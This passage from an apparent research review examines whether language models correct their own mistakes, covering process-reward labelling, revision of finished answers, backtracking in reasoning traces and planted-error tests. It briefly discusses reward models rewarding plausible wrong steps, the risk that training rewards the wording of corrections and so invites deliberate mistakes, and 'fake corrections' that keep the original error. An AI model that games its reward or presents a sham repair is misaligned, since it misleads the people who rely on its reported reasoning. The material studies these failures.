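|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. There are 12 × 15 rolls | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. 12 × 15 = 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8/8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3. 180 − 26 = 164 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. 164 ÷ 7 is about 23.4, so 23 bags | – | 0 | 0 | 2/8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. But 164 + 26 = 190, so step 3 is wrong: 180 − 26 = 154 | – | 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 1 | 1 |
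| 6. 154 ÷ 7 = 22 bags | – | 0 | 1 | 8/8 | 1 | 1 |

Hard Monte Carlo labels miss the mistake altogether. If the judge catches every correction, reflection-aware labels match those from the cessation rule.

To rank whole solutions, a program must combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a reward model has learned each kind of label well and gives 0.95 to steps labelled 1 and 0.05 to steps labelled 0. A rival solution has the same first four steps but ends with a fifth, "The answer is 23 bags." Each cell gives the repaired solution's score, then the rival's.

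| Labels | Minimum | Product | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propagation | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.000006 / 0.0001 | 0.05 / 0.05 |
| Cessation | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.002 / 0.0001 | 0.95 / 0.05 |
| Monte Carlo, hard | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.74 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.05 |

A flawless six-step solution would score 0.95 on the minimum, 0.74 on the product and 0.95 on the last step. Under propagation, the repaired solution never scores higher than the wrong one, and the product again penalizes its length. Under cessation, the repaired solution scores higher on the product and the last step, but it still ties with the wrong one on the minimum. Hard Monte Carlo labels give it the same scores as the flawless solution on all three measures, but only because they mark the mistaken step as correct. The table has no row for truncation because its labels don't determine the scores after step 3.

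Good labels are therefore not enough if the scoring rule discards them. Yang and colleagues scored each solution by its last step, which gives full credit to repaired solutions but also to those that reach the right answer by luck, because their judge must mark the final step correct whenever its answer matches the reference. If the baker's solution had divided 164 by 7 and wrongly got 22, the reference answer, that final step would have earned a 1. A process reward model used this way comes close to judging only the outcome.

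Zhang and colleagues found that scoring a solution by its last step worked best for reward models trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum of the step scores worked better for those trained on human or model judgements. This may not hold for solutions that recover from a mistake, because OpenAI's human labels stop at the first error and Zhang and colleagues removed later steps from their Monte Carlo data.

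Final accuracy can also fail to reflect differences between scoring rules. In *StrictPRMBench*, Zheng (2026) scored solutions by the product and by the geometric mean of the same step scores from a Qwen reward model. The geometric mean removes the product's penalty for length. On MATH-500, the two rules chose different solutions for 216 of the 500 problems, yet they got 372 and 369 answers right. A rule could therefore score repaired solutions too low without much effect on final accuracy.

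### Repairs, new approaches and the judge

The cessation rule gives the label 1 to both a repair and a sound new approach. This is reasonable for scoring steps, but it means that counting 1s after an error doesn't measure recovery.

Even people who write annotation instructions find it hard to separate the two. The annotation scheme in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) has a class for proposing a new angle, but its "backtrack" class covers both correcting an error and abandoning a dead end. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) avoids some of this ambiguity by training a model to write three kinds of step: ordinary solution steps, steps that report an error and steps that fix one. Attempted fixes are then easy to find, but someone still has to check that they are right. The error report also refers to the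 step just before it, whereas the baker's mistake was found two steps after it was made.

All these distinctions depend on how accurately a model labels the steps. When people checked the labels that models produced under Yang and colleagues' rules, they approved 96.3% of o1's, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's. The checkers saw each model's explanation, which may have made them more inclined to agree. Solutions to AIME problems averaged about 26 steps. Even if 96.3% of labels were right and errors were independent, only about 38% of traces that long would have every label right.

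Those judges date from 2024, and stronger models should do better. But the judges also had the reference answer, which is not available for an unsolved problem. Without it, a judge may approve a repair that only sounds right. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that current reward models often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, partly because their training data contains more correct steps than wrong ones. A false repair can be especially plausible because it names a mistake and offers a new result. If developers use these scores as rewards, they may reinforce the wording of a correction along with real repairs, or even encourage mistakes that give the model something to correct.

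## Asking a model to revise a finished answer

Evaluating each step of a repair requires a reliable judge. A simpler method is to compare only final answers. A model answers a question, is then prompted to check its work, and answers again. If the model isn't told whether its first answer was right, any improvement counts as intrinsic self-correction.

### When revision raises accuracy

The result depends on two rates. The correction rate, c, is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right. The spoiling rate, s, is the share of right first answers that revision makes wrong. In the theory of repeated revision described earlier, CS is c and CL is 1 − s. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) calls CS the "critique score" and CL the "confidence level".

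If a share a of the first answers is right, revision keeps a(1 − s) of them and adds (1 − a)c. Subtracting the original a gives

net change = (1 − a)c − as.

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly (a = 80%). Revision then corrects 40 of the 200 wrong answers (c = 20%) and spoils 48 of the 800 right ones (s = 6%). Accuracy falls to 79.2%, even though c is higher than s, because the model started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

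Revision breaks even when a = c/(c + s), which is also the long-run accuracy in that theory and is about 77% here. With the same rates on a harder test, where a = 50%, revision would add 7 points. In practice the rates also change with difficulty. Because the gain in accuracy depends on a as well as on the rates, it is a poor measure on its own of how well a model corrects itself.

### How test design produced the disagreement

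In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues reported that models improved their output by criticising and rewriting it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues disputed this for reasoning. They found that models often failed to improve their answers without outside feedback, and that some reported gains depended on an oracle, a part of the experiment with access to the correct answers.

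If a program uses the reference answers as an oracle to select only wrong answers for revision, the model cannot make a right answer wrong. The net change becomes (1 − a)c, which cannot be negative. In the example above, a loss of 0.8 points would become a gain of 4. This method is useful only in experiments, because a user who already had the right answers would not need the model.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had exaggerated the benefits of revision. They also asked whether revision improves the best first answer a model could have given, or only a poor one. A careless first prompt makes the first answer less accurate and leaves easy mistakes for the second attempt to fix.

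The survey found no successful self-correction in general tasks when the only feedback came from a prompted model. It found that revision worked with reliable external feedback, after large-scale fine-tuning (SCoRe, for example, uses reinforcement learning to train the second attempt), and in a few unusually suitable tasks, such as those whose answers can be split into parts and checked separately. In contrast, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues that models can correct themselves without external feedback.

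### Answers that are easy to check

Later results suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models without outside feedback. In one task, SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding these values can be hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The other tasks include BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of expert-level questions. The rates below are the published counts divided by the number of right or wrong first answers.

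| Model and test | Right at first | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Net change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large, SAT | 34.6% | 50% | 6% | +30.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | +3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | −0.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 25% | 3% | +1.1 |
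| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | +2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE multiple choice | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | +1.2 |

On SAT, revision works very well. On HLE, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced about three-quarters of its right answers and still scored slightly higher, because 89% of its first answers were wrong. Many of the right ones were probably guesses, and replacing guesses with other guesses can look like correction. None of the four multiple-choice score changes in the table was statistically significant.

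Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easily answers to each BBEH sub-task could be checked. Sub-tasks rated easier to check tended to have larger average gains from revision (rank correlation 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match), which supports the same explanation.

These results count against the stronger claim in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) that revision cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer without external information. The answer to a mathematics problem already follows from the question, so a model that gets it wrong may need more computation, not more information. In the theatre example, dividing 398 by 24 reveals the mistake without external information.

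Their experiment still shows how often revision fails. They gave paid human annotators and five models an answer to a mathematics question and asked which of four explanations lay behind it. On the second attempt, average human accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while the models' accuracy changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 percentage points. The prompt presented the first answer as another annotator's and asked for agreement or disagreement, which may have encouraged needless changes. On a second task, rating film reviews, revision made all five models worse, and a more neutral prompt reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

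### Finding a mistake and fixing it

Tyen and colleagues asked models to find the first wrong step in traces from a dataset called BIG-Bench Mistake. The correction method helps explain why models that often missed the wrong step could mostly fix it when told where it was. The software cut the trace just before the wrong step, had the model write a different step, and let it continue from there. The model therefore did not have to decide whether anything was wrong, and the mistake was no longer in its input.

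*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) measured finding errors separately from fixing them, using finished solutions to 500 of the harder problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Each model judged whether its wrong solutions were correct. In separate tests, it tried to correct them, first with a general request to check and then with a hint about the location of the error. The last column applies the break-even formula to the correction rate without a hint.

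| Model | Right at first | Errors detected | Corrected, no hint | Corrected, with hint | Break-even spoiling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 57% | 17% | 27% | 1.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 82% | 27% | 15% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 10% | 29% | 13% | 12.2% |

DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate model, corrected the smallest share of its errors. Li suggests that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The models classified their own errors, and DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 and corrected 5, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35% and includes the other two models' rates. The last column gives firmer evidence that a model that is right 94% of the time has little to gain from revision, and that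 changing even a small share of its correct answers to wrong ones would cancel the gain. Li didn't measure how often the models did this.

Claude 3 Haiku detected 15 of its 148 errors but corrected 43. It had therefore called at least 28 of the solutions it corrected error-free in the detection test, which suggests that it often solved the problem again instead of finding the error. Location hints lowered the correction rate for both weaker models, apparently the reverse of the BIG-Bench Mistake result. But these hints came from the models themselves and could be wrong, and the faulty solution remained in the context.

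Knowing that an answer is wrong may not be enough either. Tao and colleagues told models which of their first answers to four-choice questions were wrong, without giving the right ones. Guessing among the other three choices would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o corrected only 33%, no better than guessing, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected about 17%. Finding errors is therefore not the only difficulty, at least for the weaker models.

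### Comparing revision methods

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan et al., 2025) introduces CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on common sense, mathematics and code. Self-Refine raised average accuracy across several models by 22 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and by 7 points on MATH. Reflexion, which has a model write down lessons from its earlier attempts, lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 19 points without external tools and raised it by 3 points with them.

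The largest gains call for some caution because the average first score on GPQA was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among its usual four options. Some of the first answers may have been incomplete or badly formatted, which would make them unusually easy to improve.

Tie and colleagues also measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes and answers questions to check its own response. Applying the formula to the model's baseline scores shows how much the result depends on them.

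| Test | Right at first | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Implied change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% | 8.1% | +18.8 |
| AQUA (mathematics) | 81.3% | 36.0% | 8.0% | +0.2 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 88.3% | 52.1% | 6.7% | +0.2 |

The correction rate is highest on HotpotQA, where revision achieves almost nothing. Revision also uses more tokens. On MATH, Chain-of-Verification used about 2,000 per problem, compared with about 800 for a single answer. A fair test would compare revision with the most common answer from independent attempts that together use the same number of tokens.

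### Protecting right answers

A prompt that discourages needless changes should help if most of the harm from revision comes from spoiling correct answers. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, tested this with seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of yes-or-no questions. They apply a two-state model like the one described earlier to repeated rounds of revision, and recommend revising only when c/s is greater than a/(1 − a), the break-even condition above.

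Only models with a spoiling rate below about 0.5% avoided losing accuracy. Revision raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy. Liu and Meng then gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that made it verify its answer before revising. Its spoiling rate fell from 2% to 0, and revision raised its accuracy by 0.2 points instead of lowering it by 6.2. A 2% spoiling rate cannot lower accuracy by more than 2 points in one round, so the original loss presumably built up over several rounds.

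This is good evidence that spoiling caused the loss, but the 0.5% boundary probably doesn't apply everywhere, because the break-even point depends on the model's accuracy and correction rate. At 90% accuracy and a correction rate of 5%, revision breaks even at a spoiling rate of 0.56%. Mistral Large spoiled 6% of its right answers on SAT and still gained 30 points. The new prompt barely improved on the first answers. Preventing spoiling removes the loss, but a substantial gain requires a higher correction rate, which Liu and Meng think may take further training.

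### Repair or a second chance

A model can succeed on a second attempt simply because it got another try. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to write trick questions in the style of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test whose questions have an obvious but wrong answer. The models were not allowed to copy existing test items. Three language models graded the questions, and the model that wrote them then explained each failure, wrote itself advice and tried again.

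The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, a correction rate of about 27%. But 85% of failed second attempts failed in the same way as the first, compared with 75% expected by chance. Simply asking for a replacement worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice. In one case, o4-mini wrongly wrote that a riddle about lily pads was not part of the test, and it made the same mistake on its next attempt. The graders identified the failures and the models retried only those, so this was not intrinsic self-correction, and no valid question could be spoiled.

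*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study of programming, also suggests that some of the benefit of revision comes from having another chance. GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to repair their own failed programs in up to ten attempts. A failed program was 36 times more likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, depending on how much history the model saw, it produced the same wrong program all ten times.

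### Whether current reasoning models behave differently

Reasoning models are not consistently better than other models at revising finished answers. In the trick-question study, the five reasoning models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained about 22 points on average, as did the three other models. CorrectBench found little change for DeepSeek-V3, which it classes as a reasoning model because its training drew on DeepSeek-R1. It found clear gains for QwQ-32B, which started from low scores on several tests. One likely reason for small gains is that a reasoning model has already checked its work in the trace. The remaining mistakes are the ones those checks missed, and a second check may miss them too.

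Recent models can also fail to recognise their own correct answers. *The Self-Verification Cliff* reports that GPT-5.4-mini produced at least one correct answer in eight attempts on 54.7% of 86 competition problems, but picked a correct one on only 41.9%.

The most recent test produced some of the least favourable results. *Sci∏vot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on records of real research projects. In each of 248 cases, the model chose between an AI agent's original plan and a senior researcher's correction, then reconsidered its choice twice without feedback. Each case was shown with the two options in both orders, and the counts below combine all five models.

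| Review | Errors repaired | Errors added | Correction rate | Spoiling rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 422 | 302 | 28% | 31% | 39.2% → 44.0% |
| Second | 264 | 305 | 19% | 28% | 44.0% → 42.3% |

With only two options, changing a wrong answer always makes it right, so the two rates measure how often the models changed their answers. In both reviews, they changed a larger share of their right answers than of their wrong ones. The first review raised accuracy only because most of the initial answers were wrong. Changing the same overall share of answers at random would have raised it slightly more.

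Sun and colleagues made this test deliberately hard by choosing cases on which model responses varied. Research plans also have no quick check like substituting values into a formula. In one case, a small model had scored zero on a set of programming tasks, and Claude Opus 5 had to choose between trying a larger model and checking the scoring program. It first chose the larger model, then questioned the scoring and correctly switched to checking the program. On its second review, it switched back, relying on a premise that the project's code contradicted.

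## How often backtracking in a trace corrects an answer

A reasoning model can also change its answer partway through a trace without being asked to check it. The best-known claim about this behaviour comes from DeepSeek-AI's 2025 report on R1. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of R1-Zero stopped, wrote "an aha moment" and began to re-evaluate the problem step by step. DeepSeek-AI presented this as a sign that a model can develop advanced problem-solving strategies if training gives it the right incentives. A common reading is that outcome reward had taught the model to correct itself.

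The claim is plausible because outcome reward can reinforce corrections, but the printed excerpt is weak evidence for it. The model starts over in the excerpt, but no mistake is shown being corrected. The algebra before the interruption is correct, the part after it repeats the same first steps, and the excerpt ends before the model reaches an answer. Testing the claim requires counting how often backtracking corrects an answer across many ordinary traces.

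### What happens after the first answer

A long trace often states an answer well before it ends. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied the text after that answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They gave a language model each problem and its trace, and it listed every line containing a candidate answer, meaning the quantity the problem asked for or a value one trivial step away from it. A separate program checked whether each candidate was right. People reviewed 426 of the extracted candidates and accepted 94%.

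The researchers called the text between two successive candidate answers a reflection. In the theatre trace, line 3 gives 1,020 euros and line 7 gives 1,050, so lines 4 to 7 would count as a corrective reflection. A confirmatory reflection goes from one right answer to another or repeats the same wrong one. More than 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and corrective ones usually made up less than 2%.

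That 2% is a share of all reflections, not the correction rate. Most first answers were already right, and a model may confirm an answer several times, so corrections would be a small share even if the model fixed most of its mistakes. Comparing the first candidate with the final answer is more informative. Averaged across the five problem sets, accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.5 points from first to final answer, depending on the model. The table shows the easiest set and one of the hardest. "Errors removed" is the gain divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. This is a lower bound on the correction rate, because the model may also have changed some right answers to wrong ones.

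| Model | MATH500, first → final | Errors removed | AIME 2025, first → final | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
| Magistral-Small | 94.0% → 97.0% | 50% | 70.4% → 72.9% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2% → 90.8% | 38% | 33.8% → 35.4% | 2% |

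The later text removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors on the easy problems, but at most a tenth on the hard ones. The MATH500 figures may be too high, because about 6% of the extracted candidates were faulty and the gains are only 3 to 6 points. But at least part of the gain seems real. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first candidate, its error rate on MATH500 rose from 2.6% to 5.6%, though it used 30% fewer tokens across the five sets.

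Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) reached a harsher conclusion in *FoE* ("Forest of Errors"), which compared the first complete solution in a trace with the later ones. On AIME 2025, later solutions corrected between 5% and 8% of wrong first solutions across five models, which is close to the figures above. But they also replaced many right solutions with wrong ones. Excluding traces in which both the first and later solutions were right, Qwen3-8B went from right to wrong in 15.5% of cases and from wrong to right in 5.4%.

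This seems to conflict with the small rise in accuracy that Kang and colleagues found for the same model on the same problems. One possible explanation is that a wrong later solution doesn't always become the final answer, since the model can return to its first one. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues ended traces early, once four differently worded prompts all produced the same majority answer. On MATH500, this saved 34% to 53% of the tokens and changed accuracy by no more than 0.2 points for any of seven models. This result fits the explanation, because stopping early should have raised accuracy if later solutions had made many final answers wrong.

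Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The First Impression Problem* that models may recheck so many right answers because those answers conflict with a bad first guess. They had models answer questions without reasoning, then compared these guesses with the answers the models reached by reasoning. In the half of cases where the two differed most, traces were 21% to 43% longer. The guesses were usually poor. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right for 3.3% of the problems, compared with 76.7% after reasoning.

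To test this, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the input as soon as R1-Distill-Qwen-14B stated an answer. The reasoning after that point became 31% to 53% shorter, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. This supports their explanation, although deleting the question also removes the information needed to detect a misreading of it.

### Whether training improves correction

If outcome reward teaches self-correction, the text after the first answer should become more useful during reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after this training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of first answers rose by 7.7 points, while the gain from later reflection grew by only 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the figures were 4.6 and 0.3. This is good evidence against the common reading of the aha moment as self-correction learned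 from outcome reward, but it isn't conclusive. Unlike R1-Zero, both models had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces before reinforcement learning began, so they may already have picked up whatever correction ability those traces could teach.

The researchers also tested whether models learn to correct themselves from written examples. They took traces that stated the right answer more than six times and cut them off at different points, from the first statement of that answer to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version, keeping the total number of training tokens equal. With traces from Qwen3-8B, training on the longest version gave accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of this gain and later corrections for 0.3. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, better first answers accounted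 for 2.65 points and later corrections for 1.15.

Those training traces contained many confirmations, so a second experiment varied the share of corrections. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one Qwen3-8B trace with at least one corrective reflection and another whose reflections only confirmed a right answer. They built five training sets with different proportions of the two kinds of trace. The correction columns give the chance that a wrong candidate answer was immediately followed by a right one.

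| Corrective traces in training | Llama accuracy | Llama correction | Qwen accuracy | Qwen correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26.9% | 5.0% | 44.1% | 4.1% |
| 25% | 26.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 27.3% | 5.8% | 43.1% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 25.6% | 5.0% | 44.4% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 26.6% | 5.3% | 44.1% | 3.6% |

Neither accuracy nor correction shows a trend. Choosing traces that contain a correction does not seem to be enough to teach a model to correct itself. But the training sets may have differed little. A trace counted as corrective if it contained a single correction, even if its other reflections were confirmations, and the "confirmatory" traces may have included repairs made before the first answer. Supervised fine-tuning also trains the model to reproduce the mistake along with its correction.

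### Changes of strategy

A model can also change its approach without having stated an answer. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) looked for such changes in more than a million traces. They counted a *shift* only if the trace contained both an explicit cue, such as "wait" or "this fails because", and a material revision, such as rejecting a hypothesis, switching methods or resolving a contradiction. A program searched for the cues, and GPT-4o judged whether a material revision followed. They counted uncertain cases as no shift.

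The researchers trained three small models by reinforcement learning and also tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were cryptic crosswords, mathematics problems from MATH-500, and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides vehicles aside to free a blocked car.

| Model and task | Traces with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
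| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

Shifts were rare, and in mathematics, traces with shifts were much less accurate than traces without them. In crosswords, traces with shifts were more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers compared traces for the same clue. Shifts did not become reliably helpful as training progressed.

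The DeepSeek-R1 result is probably weak evidence of how that model normally behaves. The mathematics prompt told models to use no more than 750 tokens, while the later version of R1 that Kang and colleagues studied used about 4,400 per problem on MATH500 and got 98% right. GPT-4o also received at most 4,096 characters of each trace, so it could have missed late shifts in longer traces.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also gave the aha moment a formal definition. For a given problem, training checkpoint k counts as one if it meets three conditions:

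1. At every earlier checkpoint, the model's accuracy on the problem was below δ₁.
2. At every earlier checkpoint, the share of traces with a shift was below δ₂.
3. At checkpoint k, P(right | shift) − P(right) > δ₃.

Each threshold defaulted to 1/8. With eight traces per problem, the first condition then means that the model had never solved the problem before. Such sudden breakthroughs were very rare. Even with somewhat looser thresholds, at most 0.57% of pairs of mathematics problem and checkpoint qualified for the smallest model. But the definition excludes problems the model could already solve occasionally, where ordinary recovery would be most likely.

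### Real and fake corrections

The reasoning that follows an apparent correction in a trace may still rely on the original mistake. Jiang and colleagues tested this by inserting a prompt that signalled an error into Qwen3-8B's traces. They classed the response as a true correction if the model found and fixed the error, as a refusal if it denied the error or left it in place, and as a fake correction if it edited the text but kept reasoning from the original mistake. In a fake correction, the model fails at the last of the four acts of recovery, which is continuing from the repair.

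| Where the model was in its trace | True | Fake | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First solution | 67.1% | 32.4% | 0.5% |
| Later solutions | 4.7% | 64.2% | 31.1% |

The researchers had signalled the error, so these figures do not measure how often models correct themselves unprompted. The researchers also chose errors from the first fifth of the trace, so a model working on a later solution was farther from the mistake and had written more text that depended on it. Distance may explain part of the fall from 67% to 5%, as it may have for the desktop agents described earlier.

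The high share of fake corrections is another reason not to count cue words as repairs. It also suggests that a model is more likely to make a real repair before it has completed a solution, and counts of changed answers don't include those repairs.

### Backtracking without a written trace

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) report a more favourable result for Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that writes no reasoning trace. Instead, it passes its internal state through the same block of layers up to 30 times before answering. Because its training used varying numbers of passes, the researchers could read its preferred answer after each pass.

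The model was given 260 four-choice questions. It counted as backtracking if one option led for at least three consecutive passes, another then led for at least three, and the second became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm", the right answer. The abandoned option was usually the wrong one closest in meaning to the question.

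Cui and Ye report that 52% of backtracks ended on the right answer, and that accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked. They do not say whether the 34% is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. A difference of 34 points would put accuracy without backtracking at about 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so a relative difference (roughly 52% against 39%) is more likely.

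The result shows that backtracking can accompany higher accuracy, but it does not contradict the studies of written traces. A change in which option leads early in processing is more like a solver briefly considering an answer than withdrawing one. A written trace that records only the option finally chosen would not show this change.

### Repairs made before any answer

The studies of written traces miss some repairs for a similar reason. Suppose the model in the theatre example had checked line 1 immediately, replaced 398 with 408 and gone on to 1,050. Its first candidate answer would have been right, so Kang and colleagues would have counted it as a success on the first try. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro might not have counted the repair either, because they told the people who validated GPT-4o's judgements to ignore small arithmetic fixes and look for a change of method.

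On average, Qwen3-8B wrote about 7,900 tokens before its first candidate answer and 3,300 after it. On AIME 2025, it wrote about 12,300 tokens before the first candidate. Because so much of the trace comes before the first answer, training could improve that answer by reducing mistakes, by increasing repairs along the way, or both. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer training traces expose a model to more ways of solving a problem, but their experiments don't separate this effect from better repair before the first answer.

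The models tested in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and many are small, so current models may correct themselves more often.

### Difficulty and cause

If a model backtracks more on problems it finds hard, traces with backtracking will be less accurate than traces without it, even if backtracking helps. In d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's results, shifts were most common on Rush Hour, which the small model almost never solved, so their pooled figures of 2.6% accuracy with a shift and 16.4% without are misleading.

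Some kinds of backtracking are no more common on harder problems. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH500 and 3.7 on AIME 2025, the harder set. It did far more of its work on AIME before committing to an answer, and a count of changed answers would miss any approach it abandoned during that work.

Comparing traces for the same problem removes much of this distortion. For Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, accuracy was 38 points lower in traces with a shift than in those without one, but only about 8 points lower after d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro adjusted for the problem. For Llama 3.1-8B, the gap shrank from 18 points to 5. Most of the gap therefore came from differences between the problems on which shifts did and didn't occur.

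The remaining gap doesn't show that shifts do harm, because they may be more common in attempts that are already going badly. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one problem. In 900 of them it never backtracks, and 80% of those end correctly. The other 100 go wrong early, and only 5 would succeed without backtracking. With backtracking, 30 succeed. Attempts with backtracking are then 30% accurate, compared with 80% for the rest, even though backtracking rescued 25 attempts and harmed none.

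The same problem affects correlations that favour backtracking, such as Cui and Ye's. To find out what backtracking causes, researchers have to change whether it happens, for instance by steering the model's internal activity or by rerunning natural traces from the point where the model backtracked.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried a simple intervention of this kind. They ran each model a second time with an added instruction to reconsider, beginning with "Wait". On mathematics, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and by 6.0 points for Qwen2.5-7B, but it fell by 4.2 points for Llama 3.1-8B. The smallest model corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 23% of its right ones, so it gained because most of its first answers were wrong. A prompted second run is not the same as a spontaneous change of course. Still, spontaneous shifts had gone with lower accuracy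 in all three models, and that correlation did not predict which of them would benefit from reconsidering.

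## Tests that plant a mistake in the reasoning

Ordinary traces don't easily show whether backtracking helps, so some researchers write an error into a model's unfinished trace and check whether the model still reaches the right answer.

### How the method works

A typical test has five steps.

1. The researchers choose a problem, often one that the model normally solves.
2. They take the opening part of a trace for that problem, or start with an empty trace.
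3. They add a wrong step, written as if the model had produced it.
4. The model continues from there. The trace is still open, so the model can reject the step before it answers.
5. The researchers repeat this over many problems and compare the accuracy with that of undisturbed runs.

In the theatre example, researchers might insert "17 × 24 = 398 seats" into the model's reasoning and count how often it still answers 1,050 euros. If the model is right in 95% of runs without the planted error and 70% of runs with it, the error lowers accuracy by 25 percentage points.

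The problem and the model are the same in both conditions, so any reliable difference in accuracy must come from the inserted text. The researchers also know where the error is and can vary its type and position. In an ordinary trace, they would first have to find the mistakes. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for planting errors. Users can't edit the trace in many commercial models, so most results come from open models.

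### Replacing the start of a trace

Yang and colleagues placed misleading text at the very beginning of the trace. They tested R1-Distill models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, which had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, on mathematics, science and programming problems. They used four kinds of text:

- *uninformative* text, which rambled without mentioning the problem
- *irrelevant* text, which solved a different question
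- *misdirecting* text, which solved a slightly altered version of the question
- *incorrect* text, in which a weaker model had tried the right question and reached a wrong answer.

The researchers first showed the models each text and asked directly about its fault, for example whether it solved the given question or a different one. Larger models identified nearly all the irrelevant texts. All the models struggled with the incorrect texts, judging them much less accurately than they solved the same questions from scratch.

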